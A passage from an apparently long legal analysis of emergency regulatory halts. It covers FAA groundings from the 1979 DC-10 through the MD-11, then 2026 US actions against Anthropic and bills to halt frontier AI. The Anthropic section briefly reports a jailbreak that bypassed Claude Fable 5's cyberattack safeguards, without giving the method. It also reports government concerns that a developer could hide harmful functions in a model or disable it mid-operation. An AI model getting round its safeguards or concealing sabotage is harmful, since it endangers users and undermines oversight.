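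On 25 June, the Europeans asked the United States to readmit the planes they had cleared, but it refused. British Caledonian Airways went to the federal appeals court in Washington two days later. Lufthansa, Swissair and the Swiss charter airline Balair first asked the FAA to withdraw the rule, got no answer, and sued on 11 July. The British government and Northwest Airlines, an American carrier, filed briefs supporting the airlines.

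### Why the appeals court ruled against the FAA

The airlines relied on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under Article 33, a country must recognise an airworthiness certificate from the country where a plane is registered, if the certificate was issued under requirements at least as strict as the treaty's minimum standards. The Federal Aviation Act required the FAA to use its powers consistently with US treaty obligations.

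The FAA had withdrawn its rule on 13 July 1979, long before the court decided the case in 1981, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Judge Robb, writing for a three-judge panel, disagreed. The rule had lasted five weeks, which was too short for full litigation, and the airlines could expect the same treatment again as long as the FAA claimed the power to impose it. If courts made no exception for such cases, an agency could avoid a ruling on many emergency orders because they ended quickly.

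The government also argued that courts could not enforce the treaty without further legislation, and that judging foreign safety standards was a political matter for the executive. Robb held that Article 33 needed no legislation to take effect. The judges only had to decide whether the FAA had followed the procedure in the treaties, which they could do without assessing anyone's engineering, and it plainly had not. The FAA could reject a foreign certificate only if the other government had failed to observe the minimum standards. It had never said that this had happened, as its lawyer conceded at oral argument.

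The government's best textual argument relied on Article 9(b), which lets a country temporarily restrict flying over all or part of its territory in an emergency or "in the interest of public safety". Robb read this as a power to close airspace to all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not to exclude one model because of doubts about its design. He cited the article's place in a chapter about flight over territory and its marginal heading, "Prohibited Areas".

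Robb's narrower reading of "public safety" is more persuasive because it gives effect to both articles. The words could be read more broadly, but if they covered doubts about a particular aircraft, any government could avoid Article 33 by invoking them, and the duty to recognise foreign certificates would mean little.

The FAA also cited agreements with individual countries that allowed it to suspend an airline's permission immediately if the other government was not maintaining safety standards. Robb answered that the agency had not accused any government of this when it acted. He recognised that such an accusation was diplomatically awkward, but wrote that a government wishing to rely on this ground had to make it anyway.

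The government's last treaty argument was that the foreign certificates depended on the American type certificate and no longer had a basis once Bond suspended it. The court did not decide whether this argument could ever succeed. The record did not show that the foreign governments had relied on the American certificate alone, and Britain had demanded additional evidence on fatigue and on the plane's ability to survive the failure of a part. Robb also found that the FAA's general safety powers under the Act did not override its duty to respect treaties.

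The court set the rule aside. The airlines planned to seek money for their losses, but Robb expressed no opinion on whether they could get it. He also did not rule on British Caledonian's arguments under the Administrative Procedure Act and the Fifth Amendment, so the decision leaves open whether the FAA had good cause to skip notice and comment, or owed the airlines a hearing.

### Halting operators that another government has approved

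The FAA lost because it needed more than doubts about the aircraft to reject a foreign certificate. It also needed a reason to doubt the standards of the government that had issued the certificate. A regulator is unlikely to have evidence against those standards when it grounds a fleet, since it may not yet know why the plane crashed. Robb did not hold that the DC-10 was safe or that Bond should have let US airlines fly it.

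As a result, a country may ground its own planes and still have to admit foreign planes of the same design, which are just as dangerous to the people below if the design is at fault. In 1979, foreign governments closed most of this gap by imposing their own suspensions. By the time they lifted the suspensions, they had a detailed inspection programme, which gave the FAA a much better reason to trust their judgement.

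The foreign airlines' protection came from a treaty and a statute that required the FAA to obey it. Without them, the FAA could have treated the European certificates as evidence and still decided that they were wrong. A foreign AI developer with its own government's safety approval could use the *British Caledonian* argument against a US halt only if the United States had agreed to recognise that approval and a court could enforce the agreement.

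## The 737 MAX, 737-9 and MD-11 groundings

The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, the 737 MAX in 2019, some 737-9s in 2024 and the MD-11 in 2025. Each time, it left the manufacturer's type certificate in place and ordered owners and operators to stop flying the planes. It acted before anyone had finished investigating the cause, so it had to judge from one or two failures which other planes were dangerous.

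### Orders, directives and certificates

The FAA has three main ways to stop aircraft immediately, and they bind different people.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under section 46105(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which lets its Administrator issue immediately effective orders after determining that an emergency "related to safety in air commerce" requires immediate action. The FAA cites it together with section 40113(a), its general authority to issue orders. As with the railroad power, Congress did not say how many companies an order may cover. An order can apply to anyone flying in the United States, including foreign airlines. Those affected can challenge it in a federal appeals court, as they could in 1979.

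The more usual tool is the emergency airworthiness directive, which applies to whoever owns the product it covers, such as an aircraft model. To issue one, the FAA has to find that the danger is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft or parts of the same approved design.

The first MD-11 directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), is typical. The FAA sent it to every US owner and operator it knew of on 8 November 2025, four days after a fatal crash, and it bound each of them on receipt. The agency published it in the Federal Register on 14 November to bind anyone it had missed. The FAA claimed good cause for skipping notice and comment in a few sentences about the severity of the danger, and it hardly needed a longer explanation so soon after the crash. The public had 45 days to comment afterwards.

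A directive also lets an owner ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance, which is a different but acceptable way to address the danger. The 737 MAX order did not offer this option.

The FAA can stop a single airline by suspending or revoking its certificate. Under section 44709 of title 49, the airline normally gets a chance to answer first, but not in an emergency. It can then appeal to the NTSB, which also investigates accidents. The airline has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether an emergency exists. The board must rule on that request within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. This independent review is much faster than the one available to an airline whose planes the FAA has grounded along with everyone else's.

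In April 2025, the FAA issued an emergency order grounding New York Helicopter Tours, four days after one of its sightseeing flights crashed into the Hudson River and killed six people. The agency acted after the company fired its director of operations, who had just agreed to stop flights voluntarily. Other companies could keep flying the same type of helicopter.

A company in this position gets its certificate back by showing it is fit to hold one. The FAA revoked the certificate of Santa Monica Propeller Service, a repair station, in 2024 and later converted the revocation into a suspension under a settlement. The FAA (2026) reinstated the certificate on 17 June 2026 after reinspecting the company and finding it qualified.

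### Two crashes and the 737 MAX order

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737-8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The FAA at first let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 11 March, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), it told foreign regulators that it had sent staff to support the Ethiopian investigation. Regulators and airlines in dozens of countries grounded the plane while the FAA was still reaffirming its safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

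Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell changed course on 13 March. The emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), cites two new pieces of evidence: information from the wreckage in Ethiopia about the plane's configuration just after takeoff, and refined satellite data on its flight path. Together, these indicated "some similarities" between the crashes. The FAA found only that the possibility of a shared cause needed further investigation.

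That finding was modest for grounding a whole fleet, but it was stronger because two airlines on different continents had lost the same new model within five months. One airline's maintenance or training was unlikely to explain both crashes.

The delay is harder to defend. The FAA (2019) told Congress in May that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response. But two crashes of a new model in such a short time were also data, and other regulators had treated them that way.

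The order applied to US airlines flying the 737-8 or 737-9 anywhere, and to anyone flying either model in US territory. Both planes that crashed were 737-8s. The FAA included the 737-9, a slightly longer version, because the two had "nearly identical design features". Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for purposes such as storage, repairs or testing. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate. The ban on foreign airlines raised the same treaty problem the FAA had lost on in court after the 1979 grounding, but so many governments had grounded the plane themselves that there was probably little left to dispute.

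Every airline had to wait while the FAA reviewed the plane's automated flight control system, and none could get its planes back sooner by showing that its own pilots and mechanics were good. The review took 20 months, according to the FAA's updates. On 18 November 2020, Administrator Steve Dickson signed the order lifting the ban, but only for planes that met the conditions for return. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* explains that, for existing US-registered planes, an airworthiness directive would replace the emergency order. Directive 2020-24-02 required corrective work before a plane flew again, and airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance. Each airline could then bring back its planes as it finished the work.

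### A 787 directive that reached one US airline

The FAA had grounded the 787 on 16 January 2013 with emergency directive 2013-02-51. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) describes lithium-ion battery failures on two of the planes, which released flammable electrolyte and caused heat damage and smoke. Both planes belonged to Japanese airlines. According to a column in the trade publication AIN, the FAA acted only after Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways had announced they would ground their own fleets.

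The directive covered every 787-8, but United was the only US airline flying the 787, with six in service, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Grounds Boeing 787s, Boeing Defends Plane* (2013). The European regulator adopted the directive the next day.

United was therefore the only US airline to bear the directive's cost. This is an example of the situation *Bi-Metallic* left unclear, where a general measure affects very few companies. But the FAA's case did not depend on anything United had done. Neither battery had failed on a United plane, and the directive would have applied to any other US airline that acquired a 787-8. A hearing on United's maintenance would have added nothing. United might have had useful things to say about the batteries, but it could say them in comments on the rule.

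The number of companies affected is therefore a poor test of whether an agency has singled one out. A better test is whether the agency would have issued the same order if a different company had owned the planes, as it almost certainly would have for the 787.

In April 2013, the FAA replaced the directive with a new version, published in the Federal Register. It required airlines to replace the main battery, the battery for the auxiliary power unit and both chargers, and to install enclosures around the batteries. An enclosure can limit the damage from a battery failure even if nobody knows what started it. The original directive had covered every 787-8, but the new one exempted planes that Boeing had built with these changes before delivery.

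### Only the 737-9s with a door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight, causing a rapid loss of cabin pressure. A door plug is a panel that fills an emergency exit opening on a plane with too few seats to need the exit. Nobody died, but the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2024), issued the next day, warned that losing a plug could injure people, damage the plane or make it uncontrollable.

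This directive, 2024-02-51, grounded only 737-9s with a plug. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Orders Grounding of Some MAX 9 Airplanes* gives the FAA's figure of about 171 affected planes. 737-9s with a working exit in the same place could keep flying. In 2019, the FAA had grounded all 737-9s because it did not know what had gone wrong. This time it knew at once which part had failed, so it could issue a much narrower order.

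Alaska had 65 of these planes. It cleared 18 of them to fly because their plugs had been thoroughly inspected during recent heavy maintenance, according to a timeline by the tracking site Flightradar24. But the directive required an FAA-approved inspection method, and Alaska withdrew the 18 again. This was hard on Alaska, which had already inspected the plugs carefully, but its mechanics had done so before anyone knew what to look for.

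Boeing wrote to the FAA on 8 January about a method of complying with the airworthiness directive, according to the FAA's *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024). Boeing then had to revise its instructions, and the FAA did not approve the final inspection and maintenance process until 24 January. Alaska resumed flights with the 737-9 on 26 January, 20 days after the directive.

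The FAA also told Boeing on 24 January that it would not allow the company to expand 737 MAX production. This held Boeing to 38 planes a month until October 2025, when the agency allowed 42. Unlike the grounding, the limit rested on concerns about one company's work. Investigators soon found that the bolts meant to secure the Alaska plug had been missing, which strengthened the case for the limit.

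Using both measures made sense. Inspections could find badly fitted plugs on planes already in service, but they could not stop a factory from making other mistakes on new ones. A production limit alone would have left passengers flying on planes with loose plugs.

### From the MD-11 to the DC-10

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11F freighter, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into buildings near the airport. A DC-10, the model from which the MD-11 was developed, had lost its left engine and pylon in much the same way in Chicago in 1979. The three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later, according to Homendy's *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (2026).

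UPS grounded its MD-11s on 7 November on the recommendation of Boeing (AIN, 2025). Boeing had taken over the aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. A day later, the FAA issued its directive, which covered all MD-11s and MD-11Fs, including 109 on the US register. Airlines could then no longer decide for themselves when to resume flying them.

The directive prohibited flight until operators had inspected the planes and made any necessary repairs, using a method approved by the FAA. The agency did not approve a method until May 2026, so the planes were grounded for six months.

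On 14 November, the FAA issued a broader directive, 2025-23-53, which added the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernised DC-10. The agency explained in the published version that the planes' engine and pylon structures were similar in design. It had still not established why the engine had come off. The estimated number of US-registered planes covered rose from 109 to 167.

Few of the additional planes were flying. The aviation data company ch-aviation counted seven active DC-10s in the United States: four belonging to the firefighting company 10 Tanker, two to Omega Air and one to the eye-care charity Orbis. Another 11 DC-10s and MD-10s were in storage. The total of 18 is well below the 58 planes the FAA had added to its estimate, perhaps because the agency included planes that were still registered but would never fly again.

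None of the three operators had anything to do with the Louisville crash.

The FAA included them because it reasoned that the pylon's design might be at fault and that a similar design might have the same fault. This was reasonable as a temporary measure, given how dangerous it is for a plane to lose an engine and pylon on takeoff.

In January 2026, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reported evidence about the cause. It described a failed bearing in the rear mount that attaches the pylon to the wing. Metal fatigue had cracked the bearing's outer ring around its whole circumference, starting at a groove on the inside. In February 2011, Boeing had told operators about four similar failures on three planes, but had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight. It recommended replacing worn-out bearings with a newer type that lacked the groove, but did not prohibit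 airlines from installing the old type.

FedEx and other operators had reported at least ten failures of these bearings or the parts holding them before the crash, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026). After seven of those reports, Boeing persuaded the FAA to extend the interval for a required inspection from 19,900 takeoff-and-landing cycles to 29,260. The UPS plane had flown 21,043 cycles, so the original schedule would have required a thorough inspection before the crash. UPS had also never required the more detailed bearing inspection that Boeing had developed, which it blamed on Boeing's assurance that the problem did not affect flight safety. At an NTSB hearing in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the risk.

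These findings support the decision to ground every operator's MD-11s, since the bearings had failed at other companies too. They also suggest that the FAA could have avoided the grounding with an ordinary directive requiring airlines to inspect or replace the bearings, which might have prevented the crash at a small fraction of the cost.

In November 2025, the FAA did not know that the bearing was to blame, so it had no basis for limiting the grounding to planes with the older type. The agency and the airlines also did not yet know which planes those were. The bearing is deep inside the mount, where mechanics have trouble checking it without removing the engine, and a recent replacement might have been another bearing of the old type.

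On 24 April 2026, Rep. McGarvey's office released a letter that asked the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently because of its structural deficiencies and declining use. Declining use would make a permanent ban cheaper, but it does not show that a repaired plane is dangerous. The FAA instead approved Boeing's procedure for returning the planes to service, and FedEx resumed flights over the weekend before 11 May, as Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported. Operators must now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles.

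The cargo airline Western Global has also returned the MD-11 to service, while UPS retired all its MD-11s instead of making the repairs, according to Air Data News. FedEx plans to retire its MD-11s by 2032, as BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported on 1 December.

At least one of the older planes has flown again. *Retired KC-10 Extender Tanker Has Risen From Boneyard To Fly Again* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a former Air Force tanker, a military version of the DC-10, that is going to Omega's refuelling business. The FAA's extended directive covered this type but let the agency approve special flights, so one flight does not show that the whole DC-10 family is back in service. In July, the NTSB's final report on the crash was still months away.

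### How similar another plane has to be

In all four groundings, the FAA grounded planes that physically resembled the one that had failed, regardless of the airline's safety record. It changed which planes were covered as the evidence changed, extending the MD-11 directive to the DC-10 within a week and dropping 787s from the battery directive once Boeing was building them with the new parts.

Physical similarity to a grounded plane did not always lead to a grounding, however. The 737-900ER, an older Boeing model, has a door plug of the same design as the 737-9's. After the Alaska accident, the FAA kept collecting data on related planes and issued a safety alert about the 737-900ER. Some airlines had inspected their plugs and found problems with the bolts, but the FAA only encouraged operators to check the plugs visually, ch-aviation reported. It did not ground the plane. In 2025, by contrast,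 it grounded the DC-10 because its pylon was "similar" to the MD-11's.

The FAA's different treatment of the DC-10 and the 737-900ER is partly defensible. A lost pylon had just killed 15 people, while the lost door plug had killed nobody, and the 737-900ER had flown for years without losing one. If the Alaska plug failed because of poor assembly, the 737-900ER's shared design was also weaker evidence of danger. The burden may have mattered too, though the FAA did not give it as a reason. Grounding the 737-900ER would have stopped hundreds of passenger planes, compared with seven active DC-10s.

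None of this explains why the inspection was voluntary. Airlines had already found bolt problems on the older model, and a visual check costs far less than a grounding. The FAA could have required the check by a fixed date and let the planes fly in the meantime.

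## The 2026 federal orders against one AI developer, Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, from military work, and in June the Commerce Department restricted access to the company's two newest models. Both measures named one company and took effect before it had a hearing, much like an FRA order shutting down a single railroad. But the Pentagon used procurement law and Commerce used export law. Neither department had to find an imminent hazard under a safety statute, and neither did. The measures also did not stop Anthropic from training new models. Bills now before Congress would create the power to do that.

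### A licence requirement for two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that were using it to defend software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's other models were unaffected.

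The letter imposed a licence requirement. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* calls it an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular recipient that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

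Under export law, giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"). The restriction therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as to a customer in Toronto. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown, but the lack of a grace period left the company little choice. If Commerce had allowed a few weeks to build a nationality check, American users might have kept their access. During those weeks, though, the models would also have stayed open to the foreign users the department was worried about.

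### What worried the government, and why rivals kept selling

The government was concerned that people could bypass the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing such a bypass, or "jailbreak". Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

The controls covered two models from one developer. Nothing suggests that Commerce restricted any rival's model, although Anthropic argued that several could do the same things. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. The company also says that government researchers who tested Fable 5's safeguards agreed that the safeguards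 were extraordinarily strong.

Those tests come from the company with the most to gain from the result. There is also a reasonable case for singling out Anthropic. According to the company, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5 was the same model with better safeguards. A hole in those safeguards could therefore do more harm than the same hole in a weaker product, and a narrow bypass might be the first sign of a broader one. To justify an immediate order on that basis, Commerce would have needed reason to think that the bypass could lead to the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the bypass did not lead to them, and Commerce does not appear to have published evidence that it did.

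Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, and that the government's standard, if applied to every developer, would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. If Anthropic is right, Commerce issued an order against one operator over a weakness that every developer's models share to some degree. The 787 grounding would clearly have covered any other airline flying the plane. But Commerce has not said how serious a bypass must be to justify an order, so nobody outside the government can say whether it would have treated another developer's model the same way.

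### How the controls ended

The administration signalled early that it wanted a quick solution. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier works in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

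On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick wrote that exports of either model no longer required a licence, "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, assign staff to joint research, and provide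 computing capacity for government testing.

Much of this has little to do with the bypass that prompted the letter. Under the pipeline and hazardous-materials laws, an emergency order may go no further than the hazard requires. A company negotiating to get its main product back has no such protection. Still, Anthropic may have been willing to make many of the commitments anyway, since it had been cooperating with government testers for almost two years and described the commitments partly as an extension of that work.

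Commerce does not appear to have explained publicly why it needed to act that evening, why a deadline for fixing the safeguards would not have been enough, or why models with similar abilities could stay on the market. It had a good reason to keep some details from the public, since describing a jailbreak helps people use it, but that reason would not justify withholding them from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem.

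Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis, and later called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would also help Anthropic commercially, because it would no longer be the only company forced to withdraw its product.

### The dispute over weapons and surveillance

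The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about the terms on which the military could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

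The Pentagon answered that it, not its suppliers, decides how to fight within the law. It has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It also worried about how exceptions would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, recalled Anthropic suggesting in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request one. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the later appeal, argues that a supplier able to withhold or limit critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

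On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

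### Two procurement laws

The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. The Secretary must first consult officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

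The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare explains that a company excluded under it can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit. In a federal trial court in California, it challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

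The designations were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department said in court that the section 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Even so, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and prohibited contractors from hiring the company as a subcontractor.

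### The California court finds retaliation

The California court temporarily blocked all three measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech.

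Lin relied heavily on the government's words. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures. The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo that Michael completed on 2 March, after both announcements. The memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms privately, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the real problem. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say they were "very close". Lin thought the email weakened the government's case, since officials would hardly pursue a deal with a company they truly regarded as a saboteur. The timing alone is ambiguous, because Anthropic went public while it was rejecting the contract.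 The memo is better evidence that speech was a factor, because it lists the company's press statements among the reasons for the designation.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand. In applying the *Mathews* test, she gave the most weight to how easily the company could have corrected a mistake. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not contest, showed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it or see what the military types into it.

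The government then argued a different danger, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of its model. Its lawyers said AI models are too large and "opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The problem is serious, and testing may well miss a deliberately hidden fault. But it applies to every AI supplier, and Lin noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. She saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond.

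Lin concluded that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had also stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. It defeated a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

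### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, during what it called an active military conflict, the court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

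At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that the main issue was trust and that the Pentagon had used the designation because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if the Pentagon did not trust the company, it could simply stop doing business with it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In the California case, the government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. That would be a good reason for a designation, but Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover subcontractors.

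The panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He held that the department had enough grounds to conclude that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In his view, weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job as Secretary, and Hegseth had not violated the statute or the Constitution.

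Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but "did" is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on that point.

The two courts judged different measures. Lin's case included Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were much harder to defend as precautions for military systems. The D.C. case concerned a narrower decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy. That explains only part of the difference between the rulings, because both designations arose from the same dispute, and the judges also disagreed about how much to defer to the government's prediction of risk when it cannot point to any attempted sabotage.

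Because the rulings concern different statutes, Anthropic could win in California and still be excluded from Pentagon work. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that, a week after Lin's decision, Michael said the company was still a designated risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November.

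### Compared with shutting down one railroad

FRA's 2024 order against the Blackwell Northern Gateway Railroad also stopped one company's business immediately. The table compares it with the two actions against Anthropic.

| | Blackwell Northern | Commerce controls | Pentagon designations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unsafe conditions causing an emergency | Interim control on an emerging technology | Risk of sabotage or subversion of government systems |
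| Evidence given to the company | Specific accidents and violations, set out in the order | Verbal evidence, according to Anthropic | Four-page memo, disclosed during the lawsuit |
| Way out | 14 listed conditions | A licence, or persuading Commerce to lift the controls | A request for reconsideration within 30 days |
| Time limit on review | 30 days after a petition-backed order, unless FRA finds in writing that the emergency continues | No review reported | None that ended the designations automatically |

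The Commerce controls were closer to a safety order. Commerce imposed them in response to a reported fault in a product and withdrew them after the company fixed it. The episode took 18 days, less time than FRA has to review a railroad's petition. But it ended through negotiation, without an independent decision on whether the fault had justified the controls, and Anthropic's next disagreement with Commerce could last much longer.

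The Pentagon's action differed more from FRA's order against Blackwell Northern. FRA investigated the railroad for five weeks before issuing its order, whereas Hegseth announced his decision first and Michael finished the supporting memo three days later. FRA cited problems with track inspections, unqualified engineers and false records, all of which the railroad could correct. Anthropic could retrain a model or change a contract, but it could not take back its public criticism, and Michael did not say in the memo what would restore the Pentagon's trust.

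The government later filed its entire record on the California court's public docket, so national security does not explain the Pentagon's silence, though it can justify giving a company less information than a railroad gets. Anthropic's lawsuits took 171 days to reach a final ruling in California and 200 days in Washington. For most of that time, the D.C. designation kept the company out of new defence contracts.

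If Commerce had been required to describe the danger in its June letter, as FRA must in an order, Anthropic would have known on the first evening which fault to fix.

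## Bills to halt frontier AI and whom each could stop

Two House bills from July 2026 would create an emergency power written for frontier AI, and both direct it at individual companies. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require the Commerce Department to describe the danger whenever it ordered a developer to stop work on a model. In November, three members of Congress outlined another federal shutdown power, and California's governor released recommendations for a state one. None of these proposals is law. The only proposal that would clearly stop every developer at once is Senator Bernie Sanders's ban, which Congress itself would enact.

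### What the Commerce Secretary would have to find

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee session that month to amend the bill. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, he wanted to add language on containing models.

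Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an updated version from November that would add an Office of AI Security, penalties for near misses and broader incident reporting. It mentions no change to the emergency power, which is in section 8 of the July text.

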